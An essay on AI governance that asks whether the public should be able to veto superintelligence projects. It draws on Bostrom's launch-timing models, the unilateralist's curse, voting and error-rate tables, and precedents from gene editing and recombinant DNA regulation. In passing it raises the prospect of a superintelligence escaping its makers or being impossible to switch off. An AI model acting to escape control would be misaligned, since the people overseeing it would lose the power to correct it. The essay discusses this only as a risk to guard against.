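In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) gives reasons to think that people who understood the danger of superintelligence might still accept it, contrary to what supporters of a ban often assume. Critics compare building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of humanity. If superintelligence could have saved them all, a year's delay would lead to as many deaths on average as a 0.75% chance of killing everyone.

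Bostrom first considers a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it, and that with it medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for whom the yearly risk of death is so low that people would live another 1,400 years on average. Building it increases life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

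which holds for any *p* below about 97%. In terms of the threshold formula, *G* is the 1,360 years gained and *L* the 40 years lost, and 1,360 / 1,400 ≈ 97%. The result depends heavily on the assumed cure for aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 20 / 60, or about 33%.

Few people would act on the 97%. Bostrom notes that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He adjusts for this by giving later years less weight, using a figure from health economics, and still finds that long waits are seldom best. But under the standard formula, someone with those preferences would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double a fixed remaining lifespan. Many people would refuse that too, so the adjustment is probably too small.

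The more useful model allows for waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying now, *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Waiting a year removes a share of the remaining risk but means another year of ordinary deaths. The two balance when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With 40 years left, *m*₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. This is far below 97% because launching later is now an option, as well as never launching. Faster progress makes waiting more worthwhile: if research halved the risk every year, it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 3%.

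Bostrom adds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. His formula roughly shows how much age alone matters. The last row below applies it to humanity as a whole and assumes, for illustration, a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of extinction from other causes and almost none after a successful launch.

| Whose survival counts | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
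|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | 48% | 4 months |
| A person with 40 years left | 19% | 9 years |
| A person with 60 years left | 13% | 13 years |
| Humanity as a whole | about 1% | 38 years |

All four rows use the same estimate of the danger and the same rate of research, so the difference between 48% and 1% comes entirely from whose survival counts. Similarly, Binder (2021) found in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher one. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his paper. When he did count them, in 2003, he showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

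A reader of the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people want things that a count of life-years misses, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed, but pointed out that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so if he considered only his own life-years, he should be more willing than most to gamble.

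An informed public would therefore probably disagree. The median age of the world's population is a little over 30, so if voters considered only their own interests, most would have reason to be fairly patient. Electorates in rich countries are older and might be less patient. Many voters would also want options that a yes-or-no question leaves out. Bostrom, for example, prefers to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers could study the real system. Someone who supports that plan could still vote against launching today.

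Guessing people's wishes is also risky. Bostrom cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most, and the people responsible for making decisions for them underestimated how reluctant they were. If those closest to a patient can misjudge what she would trade, a laboratory is unlikely to judge correctly for eight billion strangers. Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. They give people a reason to consider agreeing to the development of transformative AI, but developers would still need their consent, just as a surgeon with an excellent reason to operate needs the patient's.

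## Should the public have a veto?

A *public veto* would let people stop a superintelligence project that the experts had approved, but not order the experts to build something the experts thought unsafe. Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation that her surgeon recommends, but she can't make him perform one that he thinks will kill her.

### Ways to have a say

A right to be heard requires decision-makers to listen to objections before they decide. In a consultation, they ask the public for its views. In both cases, they can ignore what they hear. A binding vote gives the public more power than a veto, because a majority could also push a project through against expert advice.

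Most calls for public involvement in AI stop short of a veto. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, notes that industry produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025, and wants teachers, residents near planned data centers and others who depend on public institutions to have a voice. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) describes Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as promising first steps. In the Anthropic project, about a thousand Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained a model on the results, but nobody asked them whether Anthropic should build a more powerful one. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* argues that such exercises are too close to the companies and could become market research at public expense.

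*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes something between consultation and a veto. A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly selected people who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. It would set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency. An assembly could also judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. For superintelligence, the advance limits could work if officials had to obey them, but there might be nobody left to conduct the later review.

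Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, want the objections of affected communities to block military AI projects "rather than merely inform them". They argue that without a veto, an organization can treat many ethics reviews as a substitute for changing its plans. In their toy model, *n* actors share responsibility for a project, and the share that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/*n*, where α is the chance that each further actor cooperates. With six actors and α at 0.95, that is about 13%. They put it at 100% with a veto, but only by assuming that the veto works. They acknowledge elsewhere that hostile interests might capture the people who hold it.

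### The case for a veto

People can change their minds later if they refuse a safe superintelligence, but they may not be able to if they accept a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and each year without a safe superintelligence does 1. If a refusal would last 20 years, then by the threshold formula people should refuse whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 20 / 1,020, or about 2%. If it would last 500 years, they should accept a chance of up to 500 / 1,500, or about 33%. So the case for a veto depends heavily on whether people can reverse a refusal.

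A second argument is that the people who build superintelligence have reason to accept a higher risk than other people do, because success would bring a company's founders wealth and power that nobody else would get. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because a developer who is content with a 10% risk may use them to launch sooner instead of more safely.

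Some developers say they want democratic control. In November 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that a constant theme of his essays was "the need for AI to be governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that nobody had voted for what the companies are doing. He also thinks nobody would vote for it, but that is a prediction about public opinion and needs evidence. His first point is hard to answer, because a process that can't end in a refusal doesn't govern the decision to build.

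### When any one developer can go ahead

A veto might also correct a problem that would arise even if every developer cared only about the common good. Suppose five developers could each build a system that is in fact dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With ten developers it would be 65%, and with twenty, 88%. The 10% is an illustration, as are the other error rates below.

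When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Condorcet's theorem explains why the majority of a large group tends to be right, but the most optimistic member of a large group is usually further from the truth than that of a small one. In 1859, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

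The curse also works in reverse, when any one body can block a project. If five bodies each have a veto, and each independently rejects 10% of good projects by mistake, together they will block 41% of good projects. In Norse myth, the goddess of the underworld agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council can each veto its resolutions, and in the early years the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations.

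| Rule for five bodies, each wrong 10% of the time | Dangerous project goes ahead | Safe project blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must approve | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of the five must approve | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five must approve | 0.001% | 41% |

Majority voting does very well here, but only because the errors are independent. If the errors had a common cause, such as a flawed safety test that all five relied on, a dangerous project would go ahead 10% of the time under any of these rules.

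The curse is a good reason for developers not to decide separately, but it doesn't follow that the public should decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse would also disappear if the developers held a majority vote among themselves, or let the tallest of them choose for everyone. Developers could reduce it without talking to one another by requiring a higher estimated value before they proceed. In one version of the model, where estimates are typically off by about 1 unit, a lone developer should proceed if she estimates the project's value to be above zero. With two developers, each should proceed only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

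However, a vote among developers favors enthusiasts, because some people who thought the project was a bad idea from the start never acquired the ability to carry it out. This is a serious problem in AI, since someone who thinks that nobody should build superintelligence is unlikely to found a company to build it. Bostrom and colleagues mention widening the vote to everyone the project would affect, but leave open whether to do so.

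Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, doubted that the unilateralist's curse matters much in everyday life. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of testing will follow and other people will catch the problem. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, expected the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and thought that future AI would be all three. AI companies' internal reviews are now a kind of later testing, but each company runs its own, so a single lenient company could still release a dangerous system.

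### Two gates in a row

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two extreme ways for organizations to combine the judgments of people who make mistakes. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead if any one decision-maker accepts it, while in a *hierarchy*, each of them must accept it in turn. The two-condition test is a hierarchy in this sense, because both experts and the public must accept the project.

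Suppose experts approve 20% of unsafe projects and 80% of safe ones, while the public, which is worse at telling them apart, approves 30% and 70%. If their errors are independent, requiring both to approve lets through 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of unsafe projects and 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of safe ones.

| Who must approve | Unsafe projects that pass | Safe projects that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 20% | 80% |
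| Public alone | 30% | 70% |
| Either one (parallel) | 44% | 94% |
| Both (series), with independent errors | 6% | 56% |
| Both, if the public copies the experts half the time | 13% | 68% |
| Both, if the public always copies the experts | 20% | 80% |

Requiring the public's approval as well as the experts' stops another 14% of unsafe projects but also blocks another 24% of safe ones. If half of all proposals are unsafe, this is worthwhile when the harm from an unsafe project is more than 0.24 / 0.14 ≈ 1.7 times the benefit of a safe one. If only one proposal in ten is unsafe, the harm has to be more than 15 times the benefit. Many people would say that extinction easily meets that condition, especially if a blocked project could be proposed again later.

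The last two rows of the table show how much the benefit of a public veto depends on voters judging independently of the experts. If voters believe whatever the experts tell them, they approve every unsafe project that the experts approve, and the veto adds no safety. But voters also need to be able to tell safe projects from unsafe ones. If they approved half of all projects at random, their errors would be independent of the experts' errors, but requiring their approval would halve the number of safe and unsafe projects alike.

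Most voters can answer a technical question, such as whether a training method makes a model honest, only by repeating what an expert has told them. Like the disciple in Goldman's example, they add nothing to the expert's testimony. They are more likely to add something when they judge whether to trust the people making the promise, as in the dispute over leaded gasoline.

### Would any past technology have passed?

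A reader of Mowshowitz's post on the 2025 statement asked whether any technology, from fire and the printing press to cars and cellphones, had ever met the statement's two conditions. The reader argued that people have panicked about new inventions so often that the conditions look like an excuse to stop AI more or less forever.

The objection is partly right. Scientists in 1900 could not have reached a consensus that cars would be safe, and cars were not safe, yet few people today would give them up. But the public can accept a technology even if some people panic about it. Millions of people chose to buy cars and cellphones while others complained about them. And if a new kind of car killed its drivers, other people could still redesign it.

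*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a more general case against requiring people to get permission. It praises Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. It argues that people already conform too much, and that those who want to stop something should have to show the specific harm it would do. Bostrom and colleagues concede that more conformity might not have made history go better, though they suspect that people remember lone rebels' successes more readily than their failures.

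Defying laws that harm other people, as Tubman and Schindler did, is very different from exposing other people to a new danger. The post's list also includes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. His act was closer to a veto, since his refusal to go along may have prevented a nuclear war. One commenter wrote that acting alone is good "until it suddenly isn't", and another replied that people in every age could have said so. That is true, but very few inventions before the hydrogen bomb gave anyone a serious reason to fear for the whole species. The historical record is a strong argument against a public veto over technology in general, but a weak one against a veto that covers only projects that might kill everybody.

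### The price of waiting

A mistaken veto can also do permanent harm, even though humanity survives it and a government can reverse it. If superintelligence would have saved people who died while the veto was in force, lifting it won't bring them back. Some of the lost growth would be permanent too. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 5% a year, and a veto delays this by five years. At every later date, for as long as the faster growth lasted, income would be about 13% lower than it would have been without the veto ((1.02 / 1.05)⁵ ≈ 0.87).

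Whether the delay is worth it depends on how researchers use the time. In Bostrom's models, the longest waits make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very fast, the risk soon falls far enough to launch, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. But if the risk is extremely high and research makes no progress, he finds that it is best never to launch. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. For example, if companies kept buying chips during a ban, they could train a much larger model as soon as it ended than they would have dared to attempt in one step before.

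These drawbacks are more an argument against using a veto carelessly than against giving the public one. Unlike a company's shareholders, the public includes everyone waiting for a cure and everyone a catastrophe would kill. But the sick are a minority, and healthy voters may not think about them.

### What counts as the status quo?

Critics also say, correctly, that a veto favors the status quo. In AI, the status quo is that companies keep building stronger models. Whether a veto would let them continue or stop them depends on what happens when nobody can agree.

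Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a proposed kind of AI chip with a built-in processor that enforces internationally agreed rules. A group of major states, the "approvers", would all have to sign any change to the rules. Any of them could veto a new restriction, so the approver most willing to take risks would determine how much risk everyone faced. But each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and without a new one the chips would lock. If extending the old rules also required every signature, any approver could halt AI development by not signing. Aarne and Petrie first treat this as a danger, because one state could use the threat of a halt to coerce the rest, and suggest letting a majority extend the old rules. They then consider keeping this veto, because it would mean AI development went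 ahead only with the consent of all major stakeholders.

A public veto could work in either of these ways too. If a project went ahead unless enough people signed a petition against it, an inattentive public would let almost everything through. Under the two-condition test, silence counts as refusal, so developers have to win people over. This gives them a reason to make their products safer, but also to spend heavily on advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls hearing colleagues say that they needed to "sell the public on AGI", because otherwise people would be angry and not let them build it.

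### Can people take a refusal back?

In practice, a refusal could last much longer than the evidence justified. Officials who enforce a ban depend on it for their careers, and researchers who might have shown that the technology was safe move to other fields. Dean Ball said that he would have kept quiet if the 2025 statement had called for never building superintelligence. He objected to banning it *until* there is proof of safety, because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a ban. If the ban stopped the experiments scientists needed to reach a consensus, no one could meet its first condition.

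One remedy is to make refusals expire so that the public has to reconsider, but repeated votes help dangerous projects as well as safe ones. Suppose the two gates above make independent errors, a developer can reapply after every refusal, and each round is a fresh judgment. A safe project has a 56% chance of passing each round, so it will almost certainly pass within five (1 − 0.44⁵ ≈ 98%). An unsafe project has only a 6% chance each round, but its chance of passing rises to 27% within five rounds (1 − 0.94⁵) and 46% within ten. A veto that people can revisit therefore protects them only if something limits new attempts, such as a rule that the developer must bring new evidence. Approvals would ideally expire too, though that is no help once someone has built a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

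### If one country refuses

A country that stops its own developers may let a rival take the lead. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours, but the race continued. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) call "if we slow down, China wins" the main argument that American laboratories and officials use against binding regulation.

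Landemore and Tang compare the race to a *stag hunt*, and think people who describe it as a prisoner's dilemma misunderstand it. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter leaves only if he expects the others to. Suppose a government values a shared slowdown at 3, racing at 2 whatever its rival does, and slowing down alone at 0. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspectors whom both sides trust could make each side more confident that the other will slow down, without a world government.

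This is a good answer if governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning. But if racing ahead while the rival holds back is worth 4 to them, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They do best by racing whatever the rival does, and trust alone won't stop them. Which game the governments are playing depends largely on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. A government has strong reason to want to be first if it expects to control the first superintelligence, but no reason if it expects the superintelligence to escape its makers.

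A veto in one country helps even on its own, because it removes one developer that might make the fatal mistake. In the earlier illustration, the chance that somebody proceeds falls from 41% to 34% when the number of developers drops from five to four. Most of the remaining protection would have to come from other countries.

### Whose veto?

Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so a simple majority of Americans is about 2%. If they refused to let American companies build superintelligence, foreigners who had hoped for cures would lose a chance at them without getting a vote. If they approved it, they would be accepting a risk of death on behalf of the other 96%. Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?*, a South African column written after an AI summit in Delhi, calls for a referendum on transformative technologies that affect all of humanity.

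Under a two-thirds supermajority rule, just over a third of voters could block the project. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, found that how much agreement a committee should require depends on the trade-off between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. When a bad project could be fatal and a rejected good one can be proposed again, the requirement should be well above half, but short of unanimity. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a veto and an independent 1% chance of wrongly refusing a good project, at least one would block it 86% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁹³).

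Large states might not accept a supermajority of countries either. Aarne and Petrie note that the others could combine against one state, for instance by passing rules that slow the kind of chip it uses. They expect the major powers to insist on their own vetoes. Smaller states, including those that build no advanced AI, could then share one veto as a bloc. If the United States, China and this bloc each wrongly refused 10% of good projects, together they would block 27% of them, far fewer than 193 separate vetoes would.

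Many governments don't represent the people they rule, so a vote by states is not a substitute for a vote by the public. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, favor a global citizens' assembly and report that one was being set up, at first to discuss the climate. Landemore and Tang also want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole world would include about 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and 40 Americans.

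Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organize a worldwide deliberation, since their models could combine the views of enormous numbers of people. It admits that the participants might not be representative, but points out that constitutions now accepted as legitimate began by excluding large groups. But later generations could amend those constitutions, whereas they might not be able to undo the launch of a superintelligence. A company that counted the votes on its own project would also have the conflict of interest that a veto is supposed to guard against.

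Countries that don't build transformative AI have the strongest complaint but the least power to act on it. They still have some bargaining power, because enforcing a worldwide limit on AI would require their help to find smuggled chips and hidden data centers. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving them a joint veto partly to win that cooperation, and mention that the power to hold up an agreement could help a group of states demand greater safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

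## What happened when societies put a technology to a public decision?

In December 2015 scientists proposed almost the same rule for editing human heredity that the Statement on Superintelligence proposes for AI. The science academies of the United States, Britain and China had called a Washington summit on *germline editing*, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that a child's descendants inherit the change. A new tool, CRISPR, had made such editing cheap and fairly precise, and earlier that year a Chinese team had tried it on human embryos that could not have become babies. The summit's twelve organizers wrote in their closing statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), that it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in the clinic "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about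 the appropriateness of the proposed application".

The organizers wanted laboratory research to continue, as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. Scientists could therefore work toward the first condition before the second was met. This avoids Dean Ball's objection to the AI statement, that a ban would block the research needed to lift it. But a superintelligence might be dangerous even in a laboratory, unlike an embryo in a dish, so AI researchers would have to stop at an earlier point.

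### How the second condition disappeared

Fourteen months later, a committee of the US National Academies dropped the requirement of societal consensus. Its report, *Human Genome Editing* (2017), would permit clinical trials that met ten criteria. For example, doctors would have to show that the edit would prevent a serious disease and that the parents had no reasonable alternative, and they would need a plan to follow the families for generations. Only one criterion gives the public a role, and that role is "participation and input", without a power to refuse. The committee acknowledged that terms such as "serious disease" were vague and that each society would interpret them differently.

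The philosopher Françoise Baylis, who had helped write the 2015 statement, called this an about-face. She noted in *Human germline genome editing and broad societal consensus* (2017) that the academies had also changed the question for the public. In 2015 the question was whether anyone should edit the germline at all. By 2017 the academies had answered that question for serious diseases and left the public to discuss whether parents should also be able to enhance healthy children. She suspected that the committee expected the safety condition to be met eventually but thought a societal consensus was out of reach.

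The change also shifted the burden of proof. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* reports that the German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament, observed that opinion had moved from treating germline editing as impermissible while its risks were unknown to treating it as permissible once they were known. Under the later view, a project can go ahead once scientists have determined the risks, even if most people still object.

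In November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. In the *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (National Academies, 2018), the organizers condemned his experiment as irresponsible, poorly designed and secretive, but said it was time to define a "translational pathway" toward clinical trials. They expected public acceptance to vary from country to country and did not require it.

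Many critics accused He Jiankui of violating an international consensus. In *Human Genome Editing*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Baylis asked what consensus they meant. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should make heritable edits to human genomes yet, but not on who would have to consent first. The conditions written in Washington had no legal force and did not stop He. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

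The organizers of the third summit, held in London in 2023, were more cautious. The Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023) calls heritable editing "unacceptable at this time" and notes that the public debate about whether to allow it is unfinished. But its minimum conditions are reasonable safety and efficacy, legal approval and rigorous oversight. *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, welcomes the renewed attention to "whether". It also notes that the phrase "broad societal consensus" is missing, and says organizers have been "furiously backpedaling" from it since 2015.

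Some of the strongest recent calls for restraint have come from the gene therapy industry. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) announced a joint appeal by three organizations in May. They repeated it that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about companies trying to normalize heritable genome editing. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* calls for a moratorium to last until, among other things, "society reaches a consensus on its use", so the 2015 condition still has supporters. The industry also has a commercial reason for caution, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the market for treatments that don't affect a patient's children.

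The pressure to go ahead is growing. In June, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that researchers had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. In *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, Stein (2026) described Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Proving this would go a long way toward meeting the first of the 2015 conditions but would not help meet the second.

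Germline editing remains illegal in many countries, mostly because of national laws rather than the summit's consensus condition. Scientists wrote that condition, and since no legislature had adopted it, other scientists could drop it when it looked inconvenient. A condition giving the public a say over superintelligence would probably be dropped in the same way if it existed only in an open letter.

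### Can a society reach a consensus?

The bioethicist Carolyn Riley Chapman thinks the 2015 condition of broad societal consensus was unattainable. In The Hastings Center's *Pursue Public Engagement, but Don't Expect 'Broad Societal Consensus'*, she points out that some people regard an embryo as a person and so reject any procedure that discards embryos. Others fear that editing would devalue the lives of disabled people, while some parents would feel obliged to give their children every advantage. More discussion won't remove these differences. She still favors consulting the public, though she expects governments, investors, scientists and well-organized groups to have most of the influence. *Human genome editing*, an article on preventing rogue actors, also accepts that universal agreement may never come and argues that its absence shouldn't stop the process.

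Baylis replied to Chapman that societies have reached such a consensus before. Her examples are the ban on cloning people and the 14-day rule, under which scientists must not grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than two weeks. She also argued that the safety condition is no clearer than the consensus condition, because somebody has to decide both when a treatment is safe enough and when enough people agree.

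Baylis's examples support a modest kind of consensus. A British committee proposed the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984 as a compromise, Parliament wrote it into law in 1990, and many people who would have preferred a stricter or looser limit came to tolerate it. Baylis expects such agreements to be fragile. Once scientists learned to keep embryos alive for almost two weeks, some of them began asking for a longer limit, and in 2021 the main international society for stem cell research dropped its blanket ban on growing them past day 14.

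Baylis also borrows less demanding definitions of consensus from communities that have long used it to make decisions. Quakers distinguish unity from unanimity, so a meeting can adopt a decision even if some members don't fully agree. In one description of Navajo practice, discussion continues until everyone agrees or the opponents no longer think their view worth pressing. These methods suit people who know one another and must keep living together. In a country of millions, it is unclear who would declare that the opponents had given up, and a company with a large advertising budget might do so too soon.

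Dutch researchers have given up on consensus as a goal. Geuverink, Houtman and colleagues (2024), in *The need to set explicit goals for human germline gene editing*, describe a project that follows 27 earlier public dialogues in the Netherlands. They want participants to "agree and disagree more precisely" and plan to pass the results to elected politicians, who will make the decision. The results are useful to a legislature that wants to know why people object, but scientists can't use them to judge whether the 2015 condition has been met, because the project is designed not to produce a verdict.

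### Britain approves a heritable treatment

While participants at the summits debated consensus, Britain had already approved one kind of heritable genetic change, called *mitochondrial donation*. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and have 37 genes of their own, which a child inherits from the mother. Faults in these genes can cause fatal diseases. In the procedure, doctors put the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

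Britain took about four years to decide. A panel of scientists reviewed the safety evidence three times between 2011 and 2014, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, published an ethical review in 2012. That year Britain's fertility regulator also consulted the public through workshops, a representative survey, open meetings, a patient group and an online questionnaire, and reported broad support. People who chose to fill in the questionnaire were more hostile than those in the representative survey, so critics and supporters could each cite the part of the consultation that favored them.

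In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the treatment by 382 votes to 128. Members of Parliament voted according to conscience, not party. Because a quarter of those who voted were opposed, Britain never had the kind of broad agreement that the Washington summit asked for later that year. But an elected body had made the decision after a long public argument, and most opponents accepted it as binding. If that counts as societal consensus, Chapman was too pessimistic.

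The approval was also narrow, covering one technique for one group of diseases. The regulator still had to license each clinic and consider each patient, and it allowed no clinic to begin until its scientific panel had reported a fourth time, in 2016. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that seven of the 22 women they had treated had given birth to eight babies, all developing normally. Some of the babies carried their mothers' faulty mitochondria at levels too low to be expected to cause disease, and the doctors will need years to learn whether those levels rise.

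Australia legalized mitochondrial donation in 2022, partly on the British model. American regulators cannot consider such treatments, because Congress forbids them to review research that makes heritable changes to an embryo. A New York doctor went to Mexico to perform a similar procedure, and a boy was born in 2016.

### Scientists set the terms at Asilomar

Forty years before the Washington summit, biologists faced a similar choice about *recombinant DNA*, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, usually inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new germ. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes a July 1974 letter in which Paul Berg and other leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance genes, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to the small rings of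 DNA that bacteria can exchange.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with safeguards matched to the danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into official guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment from P1 to P4. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria for riskier experiments, so that any that escaped would be unlikely to survive.

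The scientists at Asilomar did very well by their own aims. They paused the research before any known accident, most of their colleagues respected the halt, and the feared epidemics never came. But in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute in Boston and its suburbs, Scheffler (2025) points out that they asked under what conditions the research should proceed, not whether it should. They also did not plan to involve the towns where the laboratories stood. A left-wing group called Science for the People had objected in an open letter that such decisions "cannot be made without public participation".

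### Residents question the scientists in Cambridge

The public got a chance to decide on recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second most secure kind, for the work. Harvard announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified advertisements, but the notice described a renovation and did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June 1976 another newspaper published a front-page story about it, which reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

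Vellucci had long enjoyed quarreling with Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. He also represented people who lived next to factories and had rarely had a say in where those factories were built. At two crowded hearings he asked why anyone would do recombinant DNA experiments in one of the country's most densely populated cities, and what would go down the drains. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 levels, but Scheffler says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work. The council later extended it by three months.

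The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. He chose residents who could hear both sides. In a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because it would have split into camps that competed for the neutral votes. He had also rejected a panel of biologists, because the scientific community was divided and it would be hard to find a knowledgeable scientist who had not already taken a side.

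The board's members included a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital's board, a businessman who had been mayor, and an infectious disease doctor. They had some expertise, but none of them did recombinant DNA research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* says they heard about 75 hours of testimony and deliberated for another 25. They adopted the criminal court standard, requiring safety beyond reasonable doubt. They left aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as beyond their task.

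The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with extra safeguards. The council adopted the safeguards in February 1977 by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city and added other rules. Laboratories had to train all their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to check whether bacteria had colonized the workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee had to include a community member. The city banned experiments requiring more protection than P3 laboratories could provide, and it could fine violators $200 a day or close them down.

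George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. But David Baltimore of MIT, who had helped organize Asilomar, complained that the ordinance forbade work that the NIH allowed, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." Harvard's biologists had to borrow space at MIT and elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. In 2015 Baltimore chaired the committee that made broad societal consensus a condition for germline editing, and Berg was a member.

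The board showed that people without training in a field can question its experts productively when they have a specific proposal, access to both sides and a hundred hours, which is more time than most voters could have spent. It probably did not prevent an epidemic, since none came from laboratories with weaker rules either.

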